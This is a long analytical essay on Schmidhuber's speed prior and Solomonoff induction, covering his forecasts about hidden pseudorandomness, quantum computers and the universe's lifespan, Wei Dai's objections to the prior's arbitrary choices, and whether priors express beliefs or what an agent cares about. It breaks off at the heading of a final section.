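Physicists generally regard the timing of neutron decay as random. Schmidhuber predicts that a short, fast pseudorandom generator determines it, perhaps linking neutrons that are far apart. He thinks the generator is probably not trivial, because a universe with an obvious pattern in its noise might be too simple for observers like us to evolve in. He suspects that we lack evidence for such a generator mainly because nobody has looked for it systematically.

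One of his reasons is that no finite program can print a truly random sequence that never ends. This doesn't exclude a long but finite run of random events, because a program can contain a list of them. But S_Fast makes even that improbable, because in the recipe with coins the machine's remaining time is halved whenever it reads another bit. The program for a world with n random bits in its history has to read all of them, so it needs a starting time allowance 2^n times larger than it would otherwise. Together, all the possible histories with n random bits have a probability of only about 2^(−n), before counting the further reduction due to the laws of physics and the rest of the computation. Some 400 coin flips reduce the probability of such a world about as much as the 10^120 operations of the whole universe do. If the events come from a pseudorandom generator instead, the program only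 has to read a few bits at the start.

S_Kt has no such effect. Each of the 2^n possible outcomes of n coin flips reduces a program's weight by a factor of 2^n, but this reduction cancels when the agent sums over all the outcomes. The random world is then penalised only by the logarithm of its running time, as every world is, and M has no time penalty at all. The forecast that apparent randomness is pseudorandom therefore comes from the second factor of 2^(−|p|) in S_Fast, and one can accept a 1/t penalty for time without accepting the forecast.

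Schmidhuber says all the priors he considers favour short programs, and any particular long random history is very improbable under M. Any particular sequence of a thousand coin flips is also very improbable, yet people who see one don't conclude that the coin follows a program. An agent with M would adopt a short generator if it found one that matched the data, and would otherwise keep treating the decays as random.

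Schmidhuber applies the same reasoning to quantum measurements. In the physicist Hugh Everett's interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in a separate branch of the world. Schmidhuber says that different programs print histories that are identical up to a point and then differ, so nothing really splits. An observer is more likely to find herself in a history that a short, fast program prints. After a long series of measurements, most branches look patternless and have no short program, so he expects to be in one of the few that have one. His example is a pair of particles that start close together, with correlated spins, and then move far apart. Physicists regard the result of each spin measurement as random, but he thinks a fresh look at the data might reveal a hidden regularity that connects distant events.

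### Quantum computers

Schmidhuber's forecasts of 2000 did not mention quantum computers. The abstract of his 2002 conference paper on the speed prior includes the forecasts about the age of the universe and beta decay, and adds that large-scale quantum computation won't work well. A year later he explained that it would use exponentially growing computational resources in interfering parallel universes. This exponential growth corresponds to the discount of about n bits for a directly simulated n-qubit computer. If a world with a working 400-qubit machine is 2^400 times less probable than one in which such machines always break down, one should expect them to break down.

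That conclusion assumes that no fast program can imitate the output of a working machine. If a fast substitute exists, such as a program that already contains the two primes, we can infer little about what people in the laboratory will see from the low prior probability of the direct simulation. Schmidhuber's forecast follows only if such substitutes are also improbable, perhaps because they would have to already contain the factors of every number that anybody might ask the machine to factor.

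The 2003 list also includes a forecast he has repeated less often, that algorithms that depend on truly random inputs from their environment will not scale well in practice. He gives no separate argument for this, but if the environment contains only pseudorandom bits, such an algorithm never gets the inputs it was designed for. Programs that run well on pseudorandom numbers don't contradict him, since they evidently don't depend on true randomness.

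Schmidhuber said in his 2012 talk that the largest number any quantum computer had factored was still 15, and he called quantum computation "sexy, but dead". He is more cautious in an undated lecture for Serious Science, where he allows that machines for simulating quantum systems may work well, as may adiabatic ones, which solve a problem by slowly changing a physical system. He maintains the forecast only for universal quantum computers that could break cryptographic codes. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences notes that Google's quantum computing team has since run computations beyond the reach of classical supercomputers and demonstrated error correction. These results cast some doubt on the forecast.

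The lecture is the fullest of his later statements. It also repeats his claims that the universe won't get many times older and that apparent randomness will turn out to come from a deterministic generator. His latest dated statement seems to be a December 2018 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, in which he returns to randomness. He suggests that a student rechecking beta decay data might find that they match the second billion digits of π. He concedes that nobody has proved either that the history of the universe is random or that a short program can print it. He thinks scientists have a duty to keep looking for the program until somebody proves one or the other.

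### The premise about the programmer

Schmidhuber's view requires that our universe be computable and that it come from a process that runs many programs. Many people would reject one or the other. Even someone who accepts both, and accepts that the process is FAST, does not yet have a reason to think slow universes improbable, because FAST computes them too, just later.

Suppose two programs have equal length, but one first prints an observer's history in phase 20 and the other in phase 400. If the Great Programmer runs 1,000 phases, the fast program produces the history 981 times and the slow one 601 times. An observer who thinks she is equally likely to be any of these copies should favour the fast program by only 1.6 to 1, and the odds approach 1 to 1 as the number of phases grows. In the 2012 talk, Schmidhuber says that at any given time most of the universes computed so far that contain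 you come from one of the shortest and fastest programs. Counting copies gives very little support to the part about speed. The large discounts appear only if each additional phase is about half as likely to happen as the one before.

That assumption concerns the Great Programmer's resources and motives, about which we know nothing. Schmidhuber supports it with an analogy to ordinary computing, where jobs that need a lot of computing time are rare. The analogy may hold if our universe is a by-product of a search on somebody's machine. It gives the assumption no support if the computer is simply part of how things are and nobody has to supply its resources, as in his own 1997 picture, where "nobody presses" the programmer. No observation made between 1997 and 2000 favoured the later picture over the earlier one.

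Schmidhuber also addresses the worry that the actual programmer may use an inefficient method or an unfamiliar computer. Suppose the combined probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute is still at most proportional to 1/t. He argues that S_Fast then gives every history at least some fixed fraction of its true probability, and that its predictions will be nearly as good as those made with the true probabilities. But this result assumes the 1/t limit, so it is no reason to believe that limit. Even if slow computations are less probable than fast ones, their probability might fall as 1/t² or as 1/log t, and each rule would give different forecasts. Wei Dai, who created the mailing list on which Schmidhuber discussed these ideas, objected to choices of this kind in the definition.

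### Checking the forecasts

Schmidhuber says that nobody can verify the forecast about the universe's duration. He considers the forecast about randomness verifiable, since somebody might find the generator, but wrote in 2003 that it is "not necessarily falsifiable within a fixed time interval". A failed search could always mean that the searchers had not yet reached the right program. Running candidate programs as FAST does would find the generator about as quickly as any method could, but there is no known upper limit on how long that would take.

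Schmidhuber gives several reasons why discovering the generator might take very long. The second billion bits of π look random to anyone who doesn't know where they come from. The data may also have gaps. The pattern in the numbers from 1 to 100 is obvious, but somebody who sees only 7, 19, 54 and 57 will probably miss it. He also allows that the program of the universe may somehow prevent its inhabitants from discovering the generator, much as Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents them from measuring the precise state of an electron.

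Schmidhuber's defence is that accepted theories also make claims nobody can check. Physicists believe that apples fall on planets in other galaxies because one law for all apples is simpler than a separate law for each planet. He argues that the same preference for simplicity favours a universe without true randomness.

The comparison with gravitation is not quite fair, because we already have a law of gravitation that fits the apples we can see, and extending it to other galaxies makes the theory shorter. Nobody has a generator that fits the decay times of even a few thousand neutrons. Until somebody does, calling the decays random gives the shortest description anyone can write down, and Schmidhuber is predicting that a shorter one exists. He could be right, but his confidence comes from S_Fast, and so from the premise about the programmer, and the decay data have so far given no further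 support for it.

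## The view that the predictions come from arbitrary choices in the definition

In *on formally describable universes and measures*, Schmidhuber (2000) announced his theory to the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist, on 6 December 2000. His summary ended by predicting hidden pseudorandomness and an early end to the universe. Within two weeks Wei Dai had objected that S_Fast penalises long programs too heavily and depends on an arbitrary choice of computer. The prediction of an early end also depends on how one handles probabilities that do not add up to 1. Someone could penalise slow worlds and still make all three choices differently.

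### The doubled charge for length

Dai began with random strings. A program that prints a random string of n bits has to contain the string, so M gives it a probability of about 2^(−n), as a fair coin would. S_Fast counts length twice and gives it about 2^(−2n). Dai saw the sense in favouring strings that are fast to compute, but a random string is fast to copy out, and he saw no reason to make such strings much less likely than they have to be. He suspected that this was why S_Fast predicts a pseudorandom universe when the other priors apparently do not.

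Schmidhuber answered in *Re* (2000) that this was "not quite true". Even the most permissive priors in his paper give vanishing probability to truly random universes, and S_Fast adds only that the generator must be fast. The permissive priors also allow generators so slow that nobody could ever detect them.

Dai (2000), in *Re*, replied the same day that Schmidhuber had not addressed the issue. Each random universe has a very small probability, but there are so many of them that the two effects cancel out. He asked Schmidhuber to compare two programs. X contains the laws of our universe and reads the rest of its input as the outcomes of chance events. Y contains the same laws but treats the rest of its input as a program for a pseudorandom generator, which supplies the outcomes. Dai assumed that X is a little shorter than Y.

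Suppose a history takes t steps and contains n chance events, each with two equally likely outcomes. X needs n bits of input to print one particular history, which makes |X| + n bits in all. There are 2^n such histories, and their combined weight is

S_Kt: 2^n × 2^(−|X|−n) / t = 2^(−|X|) / t

S_Fast: 2^n × 2^(−2|X|−2n) / t = 2^(−2|X|−n) / t

The number of chance events, n, does not appear in the total weight under S_Kt, whereas each chance event halves the total under S_Fast. If Y runs a generator of |g| bits, Y's weight is 2^(−|Y|−|g|)/t under S_Kt and 2^(−2|Y|−2|g|)/t under S_Fast, and n appears in neither.

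For example, suppose X has 1,000 bits, Y has 1,020, the generator has 100, and all running times are equal. Under S_Kt, X outweighs Y with this generator by 120 bits, however many chance events there are. Even all possible generators together cannot outweigh X, because their combined weight is at most 2^(−1020)/t. Under S_Fast, the penalty is 2,000 + n bits for X, where n is the number of chance events, and 2,240 bits for Y with its generator. The two have equal weight after 240 chance events, and after 1,000, Y with its generator outweighs X by 760 bits. Differences in running time do not cause this result, and a slower generator would have less weight.

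These are the weights before the agent has seen any outcomes. A truly random sequence soon rules out any particular short generator. But a program can also list the outcomes so far and use a generator for the rest, so the agent can still suspect that a generator produces the events it has not yet seen.

Dai thought that "each new bit of information should cost a factor of 2, not 4". Otherwise, he said, one could in theory compute the entire history of the universe from the information in a single tea leaf. In the example, Y and its generator together have only 1,120 bits. A tea leaf could easily hold more than that about past chance events. One could run every program of that length, keep the ones whose history contains exactly this leaf, and read off the rest of history.

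Schmidhuber accepts that a finite amount of information may be responsible for everything that happens, and that free will would then be an illusion in a certain sense. The same would be true in any deterministic universe with a simple beginning, so the tea leaf example is not a refutation. It is odd, though, that an agent should be almost certain it lives in such a universe before it has observed anything, and that its certainty should depend on one factor in a formula.

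Schmidhuber has a reason for the factor. In his recipe with coins, halving the remaining time gives equal shares to the programs that continue with a 0 and those that continue with a 1. A single computer that runs every program has to divide its time in some such way, and a world with n chance events comes in 2^n versions that must share that time.

However, one can accept all of this and still count length once. Filan and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

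S_Kt(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−i) × (the number of programs that print x in phase i)

S_Fast gives a program of |p| bits a weight of only 2^(−|p|) within each phase, while this formula gives every program full weight. An observer could believe in the Great Programmer, FAST and the halving of the phases, and think she is equally likely to be any of her copies within a phase. She would then end up with S_Kt and have no reason to expect hidden generators. The doubled penalty on length therefore does not follow even from Schmidhuber's own story.

 

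The choice still matters in practice, since *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* uses the version with both factors.

### The choice of machine

In his next message, Dai asked what made FAST the natural choice and what would happen on a different computer. A quantum computer can produce some strings much faster than an ordinary one, so the prior would change. He also imagined a computer with an instruction to duplicate itself and run two programs in parallel. Each copy could duplicate itself again, and another instruction would join the copies' outputs. For this computer he proposed an alternative to FAST called FASTER, which in phase i runs every program of up to 2^i bits for 2^i instructions.

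Phase 5 of FAST takes 160 instructions. Phase 5 of FASTER runs about 8.6 billion programs for 32 instructions each, but the duplicating computer finishes it in 32 units of time because it splits in two whenever a program reads another bit. If phase i again has probability 2^(−i), a program that needs t steps first finishes in about phase log2 t, whatever its length, so its weight is about 2^(−|p|)/t, which is S_Kt again. Dai pointed out that such a prior would still meet Schmidhuber's 1/t limit on slow computations, but would not imply that apparent randomness is pseudorandom.

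Schmidhuber replied on 20 December that FAST is optimal up to a constant factor and that FASTER is not. This is true on an ordinary computer, where FASTER may take around 2^t steps to run each program for t steps. He compared the duplicating computer to an "infinitely accelerating computer" that the list had discussed earlier. He wrote that his paper assumes no machine more powerful than a general Turing machine, and that quantum physics does not require one. Duplicating forever leads to uncountable sets, which are too large for any list to contain all their members. He rejects these sets because we have no evidence that we need them to explain the world, and they make the explanation much more complicated.

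The reply about quantum physics does not address Dai's question, which was how long the computation takes. A speed prior depends on that time, and the reply shows only that an ordinary machine can eventually compute whatever a quantum computer can. The reply about uncountable sets applies only to a machine that runs forever. After k rounds of duplication there are at most 2^k copies, and every finite history is computed after finitely many rounds. It is reasonable to doubt that any Great Programmer has a machine that grows like this, but that doubt is a guess about the hardware.

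The appeal to simplicity is more persuasive, since a machine with additional instructions takes more bits to describe. But those instructions have to be described only once, and they can greatly reduce the discount for running time. For example, directly simulating a 400-qubit quantum computer that performs a million operations has a discount of about 420 bits on an ordinary machine and about 20 on a quantum one. S_Fast treats a factor of four in running time as equivalent to one bit of length, so this 400-bit difference is equivalent to 200 bits of length. If machines were scored in the same way, and no faster substitute for the direct simulation existed, the quantum machine would be the better explanation of such a computer provided that its additional instructions took fewer than 200 bits.

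Other beliefs also change with the machine. On Dai's duplicating computer, as on any parallel machine, the 33-bit penalty for eight billion lives practically disappears if the minds do not interact. A quantum machine can get random outcomes by measuring its own qubits, so chance events no longer make the program longer and a hidden generator has no advantage, even under S_Fast.

M also depends on the choice of machine, but to a limited extent. In 1999 a member of the list objected that one could wire the program for a universe with magical flying rabbits into a universal machine, making that universe more probable than ours on that machine. Schmidhuber (1999), in *Re*, answered that even on the flying-rabbit machine, the shortest programs for almost all universes would be almost as long as on any other universal machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translation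 program, whose length does not depend on the universe.

A change of machine therefore multiplies or divides M by at most a constant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts as predictions of the theory only those that hold for every universal machine. The constant can be very large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a bound under which a difference of up to 100 bits in program length can change the relative weight of a hypothesis by a factor of up to 2^200. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites examples by Leike and Hutter in which any policy in any environment is optimal for an agent with a suitably chosen machine. But for a given pair of machines, the same limit applies to a world that takes a thousand steps to compute and to one that takes 10^120.

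Speed priors have no such limit. Suppose that a program p prints a world's observations in t steps on one machine, and that every program for them on a second machine takes at least t² steps. S_Kt gives the observations at least 2^(−|p|)/t on the first machine and at most 1/t² on the second. The ratio is at least

t × 2^(−|p|)

and for short programs with ever longer running times it exceeds any constant.

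Filan and colleagues assume that one ordinary machine can imitate another in at most a fixed power of the original number of steps. The runtime discount, in bits, is then at most a fixed multiple of the original plus a constant. A change of this size can still reverse a close comparison. If p is 15 bits shorter than q but takes 2^30 steps to q's 2^20, p leads by 5 bits, but q leads by 5 bits on a machine that squares both running times. Nobody has found a fixed power that works in general between ordinary and quantum machines.

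Schmidhuber says that if our universe comes from his coin recipe on some machine, the true distribution is "not essentially different" from the one we would estimate using our own machine. This holds if each machine can imitate the other with a constant slowdown, but it can fail if the slowdown grows with the length of the computation. The doubt about quantum computers requires an ordinary machine, so it doesn't count if only machine-independent predictions do. Dai later stopped believing that there is a correct prior to find, and came to treat a prior as expressing what one cares about.

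### Probability left over for no further data

Under S_Fast, the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 add up to less than one. Schmidhuber's forecast of a short future treats this shortfall as a real chance that the world ends. S_Kt and M also have a shortfall, because some programs print the history and then print nothing more. Speed priors have an additional shortfall because every program's weight falls as its running time increases.

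Suppose that only one program fits the data, and that it has printed a million bits at one step per bit. Its weight under S_Kt is 2^(−|p|)/1,000,000, and after the next bit it will be 2^(−|p|)/1,000,001. The next bit therefore has a probability of about 0.999999, which is about one in a million short of 1. Over the next million bits the weight falls by half, so the total shortfall is 50%. If the shortfall is the chance that the world ends, this is Schmidhuber's even chance that the universe will reach twice its current age.

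In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) defend a similar reading, in which the shortfall is the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning that it will receive no more observations. They prove that for AIXI, an idealised reward-seeking agent with a universal prior, this estimate tends to zero the longer the agent survives, whatever the true probability is. In the example, the estimate of an agent with S_Kt also falls, and after two million bits it gives the next step a one in two million chance of death. But these estimates shrink so slowly that over an endless future they still add up to certain death. Under M, the weight of the one remaining program would not fall at all.

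Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider it just as natural to treat the shortfall as ignorance. On this view some hypotheses have simply stopped making predictions, which says nothing about whether the world will stop. They know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death. They also see no canonical way to redistribute it. The most common proposal is Solomonoff's, which rescales the probabilities after every bit:

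probability of 0 after x = S(x0) / (S(x0) + S(x1))

In the example, rescaling raises the probability of the next bit from 0.999999 to 1, and does the same at every later step, so the agent no longer forecasts a short future. This does not make the agent less accurate, because rescaling can only raise the probability of the bit that actually comes. For M, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) derives from Solomonoff's theorem that the rescaled version predicts just as well as the original.

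Rescaling keeps the bias towards continuations that are quick to compute, because it divides the probabilities of both bits by the same number. Suppose two programs of equal length have printed the same million bits in a million steps. One prints a 0 at the next step, and the other computes for three million more steps and prints a 1. S_Kt gives the 0 a probability of 50% and the 1 a probability of 12.5%, with the other 37.5% assigned to neither. After rescaling, the probabilities are 80% and 20%. M would give 50% to each.

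Under S_Fast, rescaling also affects the comparison between X and Y. When X reads the outcome of a chance event, each of the two longer programs gets a quarter of the previous weight, and the other half is assigned to neither. If that missing half is treated as a chance of death, a truly random world has an even chance of ending at every coin flip, and most worlds that last through many flips contain a generator. Rescaling after every bit turns the two quarters into halves, so X gives each outcome a probability of one half. With this rescaling, the agent in the 100-bit generator example gives the generator's sequence a probability of only about 2^(−120), much as it would under S_Kt.

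The agent could instead rescale only once, dividing the probability of every history with 1,000 chance events by the total for all such histories. The generator would then keep its lead of 760 bits. So even with the doubled penalty, whether the agent predicts hidden pseudorandomness can depend on when it rescales. This calculation includes only X and a single generator. The answer is less clear when all programs are included, and Filan and colleagues leave open how well S_Fast predicts random data.

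### Which beliefs survive

The table starts from S_Fast on an ordinary machine and changes one choice at a time. The duplicating machine uses FASTER, and the quantum machine gets its random outcomes from its own measurements.

| Belief | Length counted once | Duplicating machine | Quantum machine | Rescaling after every bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent randomness comes from a hidden generator | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears for X against one generator |
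| The future will be short | Remains | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| Large quantum computations are improbable | Remains | Remains, unless the copies can combine their results | Mostly disappears | Remains |
| Eight billion minds alone are 33 bits less probable than one | Remains | Disappears if they do not interact | Remains | Remains where the next bit depends on it |
| Cheap continuations are more probable than slow ones | Remains | Remains for work that copies cannot share | Remains for work that qubits cannot speed up | Remains |

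## The view that the discount reflects the agent and not the world

In December 2000 Dai argued with Schmidhuber about which prior is right, but a year later he was asking whether any prior can be right. If none can, a speed prior makes no true or false claim about slow worlds, and its discount is a fact about the agent. The discount might express how little the agent cares about what happens in slow worlds, as Dai came to think, or how far a fallible reasoner should trust a long chain of inference.

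### Caring about some worlds more than others

Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, supposes that only two universes are possible, A with a weight of 0.9 and B with a weight of 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment that has one result in A and another in B. Before the experiment, you can bet $10 at even odds on A's result. The expected gain is $8, so the usual advice is to bet. But you would win $10 in A and lose $10 in B, so if you cared only about B, you would decline. The weights affect your choice only if you let them measure how much each universe matters to you, and Dai sees nothing that forces you to.

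Hal Finney, another member of the everything-list, objected that the weights must determine what people can expect to experience, because otherwise the theory that all universes exist predicts nothing. He argued that someone who cares only about the improbable outcome of a bet will usually lose his money. Dai replied that evolution would eliminate such people if there were only one universe. But if universes A and B both exist, someone who cares only about B does very well there, and badly only in a universe he doesn't care about. Finney then imagined running a simulation of one world nine times as often as another, so that the inhabitants would plausibly be more likely to experience the first. Dai answered that the inhabitants wouldn't notice any difference, and that it still wasn't obvious why they should care nine times as much about the first world.

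The same reply applies to Schmidhuber's argument. Dai asked why he should care about each universe in proportion to S_Fast, rather than a measure of his own choosing, even if a Great Programmer is running every universe with FAST. He proposed that all possible universes exist, that there are no objective weights, and that the weights a person uses are part of that person's preferences.

### The bank's encryption key

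In January 2002 Dai illustrated this with an example in which a bank's encryption key is worth $4 million to you. You can crack it by building a quantum computer for $2 million or a classical one for $3 million. The classical computer works in every world, while the quantum computer works only in those that are slow to compute.

| Choice | Result in slow worlds | Result in fast worlds |
|---|---|---|
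| Quantum computer | Gain $2 million | Lose $2 million |
| Classical computer | Gain $1 million | Gain $1 million |

If you believe the universal prior, you expect both computers to work and build the quantum one, which is cheaper. If you believe the speed prior, you expect the quantum computer to fail and build the classical one. If a prior gives slow worlds a share p of the total weight, the quantum computer is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 million dollars, which is more than the classical computer's 1 million if p is above three-quarters.

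A speed prior makes p tiny if the quantum computer is large. Suppose the slow world takes 2^400 times as many steps as the fast one, and no quicker program can replace it. Under S_Kt, you should then build the quantum computer only if the program for the fast world is at least 402 bits longer than the program for the slow one.

Dai then redescribed the choice as one in which both kinds of world exist and your decision affects both. If you build the quantum computer and not the classical one, you end up $1 million richer in each slow world and $3 million poorer in each fast one. Someone who builds the classical computer because of a speed prior knows this, but doesn't care very much about the slow worlds. Now p is the share of her concern that goes to slow worlds, and the threshold is still three-quarters.

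She makes the same choice on either description, because an expected value multiplies a weight by a value and only the product affects the decision. Nobody could tell from her choices whether she doubts that the quantum computer will work or cares little about the worlds where it does. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi describes a similar difficulty with inferring probabilities from bets. You might prefer a dollar if there is no hyperinflation to ten dollars if there is, even if you think hyperinflation quite likely, because the ten dollars would then buy very little. He considers replacing the money with something that is good in any event, such as a happy planet appearing far away. That fixes the bet on inflation but not a bet on quantum computers, because an agent that cares little about slow worlds will pass up a planet that would appear in one, just as it would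 if it thought such worlds improbable.

Finney had trouble understanding this view. He asked why anyone should care more or less about slow worlds, and what could influence the decision. Dai said he saw no reason to, and cared about slow and fast worlds equally. But he thought the choice was arbitrary and needed no more justification than a preference for abstract art over representational art. One might, for example, care less about what happens in simulations than about what happens outside them.

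Finney thought the question was empirical, since you could build a small quantum computer and see whether it worked. He also asked why seeing it fail should change what anyone cares about. Dai answered that seeing it fail changes only which worlds you can affect. Before the experiment, one decision determines what you do in both kinds of world. Afterwards, the versions of you who saw the computer fail can no longer affect the slow worlds, so they can ignore them when choosing. If p is one half, a reliable test is therefore worth up to $500,000, because it lets you build the quantum computer in the slow worlds and the classical one in the fast ones. You would make the same choices and value the test at the same amount if you updated on the result in the ordinary way.

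### Whether the choice is only a matter of taste

Dai's later essay *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* compares this reading with three others, on which probabilities are beliefs about which world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds one is in, or degrees of reality. He objects to those three mainly because they are arbitrary. Any particular prior contains some information, such as which universal machine it uses, even though a prior is supposed to represent total ignorance. He leans towards reading probabilities as degrees of concern because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. If he is right, counting length twice or choosing an ordinary machine over a quantum one is not an error either.

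A commenter asked why, in that case, one shouldn't just care about the worlds where everything turns out as one wishes. Dai replied that people don't have such preferences. Given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, would you put all your money into lottery tickets? If you would carry on much as before, you probably already care more about simple worlds.

The same test gives much less support to a speed prior, because people act as if simple regularities will continue, but hardly anyone has a preference about running times. Suppose you learned that all possible worlds are real, and that yours takes 10^60 steps to compute, not 10^40 as you had thought. S_Kt would divide your world's weight by 10^20, but few people would conclude that their neighbours' suffering mattered 10^20 times less than they had believed.

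Matolcsi doubts that even simplicity deserves a special place. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he says he finds weighting worlds by how dramatic they are about as compelling as weighting them by simplicity, with half the weight on the most dramatic world, a quarter on the next, and so on. He guesses that only about 0.1% of his concern follows mathematical simplicity, yet he acts almost entirely as if the world obeys simple laws. Objects all fall with the same acceleration, which one would not expect in the most dramatic world, and he has little idea how his actions could benefit a dramatic world that looks like this one. By his rough numbers, about 99% of his influence on what he values comes through simple worlds. An odd set of initial preferences may therefore make little practical difference, provided the favoured worlds look different from the one the agent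 observes. A preference for fast worlds is harder to neutralise, because a fast world may produce exactly the same observations as a slow one.

It is also hard to believe that probabilities are purely a matter of preference. If a friend says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room, Matolcsi thinks he is wrong in a way that somebody who prefers vanilla to chocolate is not. Dai could answer that the friend probably doesn't care much about worlds with Bigfoot next door, and has miscalculated what follows from his own weights. But then the friend's mistake would only be about his own preferences, and he seems to be mistaken about what is in the next room.

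*PSA*, a recent summary of the debate, likewise calls reading the prior as a measure of concern "a bit unmotivated". It suggests dropping the weights and adding up everything of value across infinitely many worlds, using numbers for which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. The post acknowledges that the total would then depend on the order of the sum. Someone would still have to choose that order, and adding worlds in the order in which a computer finishes them could make running time affect the total again.

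### From error to mismatch

If the weights measure how much the agent cares about each world, an agent with a speed prior is not mistaken about the universe. In the earlier example, where a 10-bit and a 12-bit program disagree about the next bit, both worlds exist, and the 33% that S_Kt gives one of them is that world's share of the agent's concern. A well-informed observer could not forecast the next bit any better, since each bit comes next in one of the two worlds. The agent's weights are distorted only if they differ from those of the people who built it to act on their behalf, so whether there is a distortion depends on who those people are and what they value.

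The mismatch can be very large. Suppose two worlds have equally long programs, but one takes 10^20 steps to compute and the other takes 10^50. A builder who shares Dai's indifference to running time values a life equally in both. An agent with S_Kt values one life in the fast world as much as 10^30 lives in the slow one. If it has to choose between helping one person in the fast world and 10^29 people in the slow one, it will help the one person.

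S_Kt gives a world that consists only of eight billion minds one eight-billionth of the weight of a world that consists of one mind. If the agent values all lives within a world equally, the larger population exactly offsets the lower weight, so the agent cares about the eight billion people together as much as about the one person alone. A builder who thinks that more lives matter more would consider this a serious fault. The effect nearly disappears in a universe that already takes 10^120 steps to compute, because another eight billion people hardly change the running time and so count almost in full.

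Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, warns against building a fixed universal prior into an AI, because the AI would believe that uncomputable phenomena can't exist, whatever evidence it saw. A 1/t rule is less drastic, since it gives slow worlds a small weight instead of none. But if these weights are preferences, the agent has no more reason to revise them on reflection than to revise its other goals.

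### Errors in long arguments

One can also defend a penalty for slow theories without supposing that anyone cares less about slow worlds. People make mistakes when they reason, and a long argument has more places for a mistake. Suppose a theory has m assumptions, each with a probability ε of being false, and it takes n steps of inference to derive the observations, each with a probability δ of containing an error. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole argument is sound is

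(1 − ε)^m × (1 − δ)^n

This formula can be compared with a prior over programs by treating a program's bits as its assumptions and its running as the derivation. If ε is one half and δ is zero, the formula becomes 2^(−m), which is the universal prior's rule for a program of m bits. If δ is above zero, every step multiplies the probability by 1 − δ, which is the geometric penalty with β = 1 − δ. An error rate of one in a million per step gives β = 0.999999, as in the earlier examples.

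The formula does not give a 1/t rule for any error rate, so even if the argument works, it supports neither S_Kt nor S_Fast.

The view bears on disputes about quantum mechanics. Everett's many-worlds theory assumes little more than the Schrödinger equation, which describes how a quantum state changes over time, and has to derive the apparent randomness of measurements. The physicist Roger Penrose adds a law that makes the state collapse into a single result. This extra assumption builds in the randomness, so his theory needs a shorter derivation than Everett's.

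The choice depends on δ, the chance that a step of inference is wrong. Suppose Penrose's theory needs two more assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being false, and Everett's needs 50 more steps of inference. The two assumptions reduce the probability that Penrose's argument is sound to 81% of what it would otherwise be. If δ is 1%, the 50 steps reduce the probability for Everett's to 61%, so Penrose's argument is more likely to be sound. If δ is 0.1%, they reduce it only to 95%, so Everett's is more likely to be sound. The two are equally likely to be sound when δ is about 0.4%.

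This comparison may be too favourable to Everett's theory, because it assumes that the derivation exists and is merely long. *Probability in the Everett World* (Price, 2006) describes two common objections: that the theory can't make sense of probability, and that it can't explain why probabilities follow the Born rule, the standard formula for the chances of quantum results. The physicist David Deutsch tried to answer both by arguing that, under reasonable assumptions, a rational agent in Everett's world must adopt the Born rule, and the philosopher David Wallace developed the argument. Their additional assumptions belong in m. If the objections are correct, the derivation has a gap, which is a different problem from its length.

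### Steps of reasoning and steps of the world

When you throw a ball, it follows its path at once, although a physicist may need a lengthy derivation to work out that path. The n in the formula counts the steps in her derivation, whereas the t in a speed prior counts the steps a computer takes to print the observations. The two numbers can be very different. A derivation of the Born rule, if it succeeds, covers a machine with 400 qubits as well as a machine with one, but directly simulating the 400-qubit machine takes about 2^400 times as long as simulating the one-qubit machine.

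A mistake in the derivation also has no effect on the ball. The factor (1 − δ)^n is the probability that the physicist has reasoned correctly, which is different from the probability that her theory is true. Suppose she derives in 50 steps, with a 1% error rate, that her theory predicts one particular result out of ten. There is a 60.5% chance that the derivation is sound. If it isn't, she has no idea what the theory predicts and gives each result a 10% chance. Given the theory, the result she derived therefore has a probability of

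0.605 + 0.395 × 0.1 ≈ 0.64

If that result occurs, her theory loses about 0.6 bits to a rival that obviously predicted it. With an even longer derivation it would lose more, but never more than log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, for this experiment. If another result occurs, the theory is not ruled out, because the derivation may have been wrong. The possibility of errors in reasoning weakens the evidence both for and against the theory, but gives her no reason to lower its prior probability.

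For an ideal agent, which computes every hypothesis correctly, δ is zero and the penalty disappears, so the argument gives no reason to build a speed prior into such an agent. The argument may still explain why people are wary of theories with long derivations, and they are often right to be wary of the derivations.

### The best prediction in k steps

Even a reasoner who never makes a mistake may lack the time to run a slow model. Cohen discussed this case in reply to the worry that his agent, with its geometric penalty, would need an impractical amount of data before it took a realistic quantum world seriously. He considered the probabilities a machine can produce in k steps that best approximate the true ones, meaning that encoding the data with them wastes the fewest bits on average. He suggested that these "might as well be objective probabilities" to an agent limited to k steps, since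 it cannot access any finer structure.

Cohen called the idea "shady", but drew some consequences from it. He expected his theorems to hold for an agent that considers only models that run within k steps, with the best such model in place of the true one. The agent would reach the limit of its abilities much sooner, though the limit would be lower. He thought a computing budget larger than the human brain's should be enough to make it intelligent in practice.

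Suppose a generator needs a billion steps to produce each bit, there is no shortcut, and k is a million. The best the agent can do is give each value a 50% chance. These forecasts are well calibrated if about half the bits are 1s, and the agent does as well as anyone could at predicting a fair coin. But someone with a faster computer could work out every bit in advance and win every even-odds bet against the agent. The agent can therefore treat the k-step probabilities as objective only as long as it doesn't deal with anyone who can compute more.

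Probabilities of observations leave open what exists. An engineer can model air as a smooth fluid without doubting that it consists of molecules. Likewise, a reasoner with limited time can use a fast model for predictions and keep a separate opinion about the world, with no discount for running time. An agent with a speed prior uses the same weights to predict observations and to judge what exists, so it comes to doubt whatever its fast model leaves out.

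## Does evidence correct the errors?

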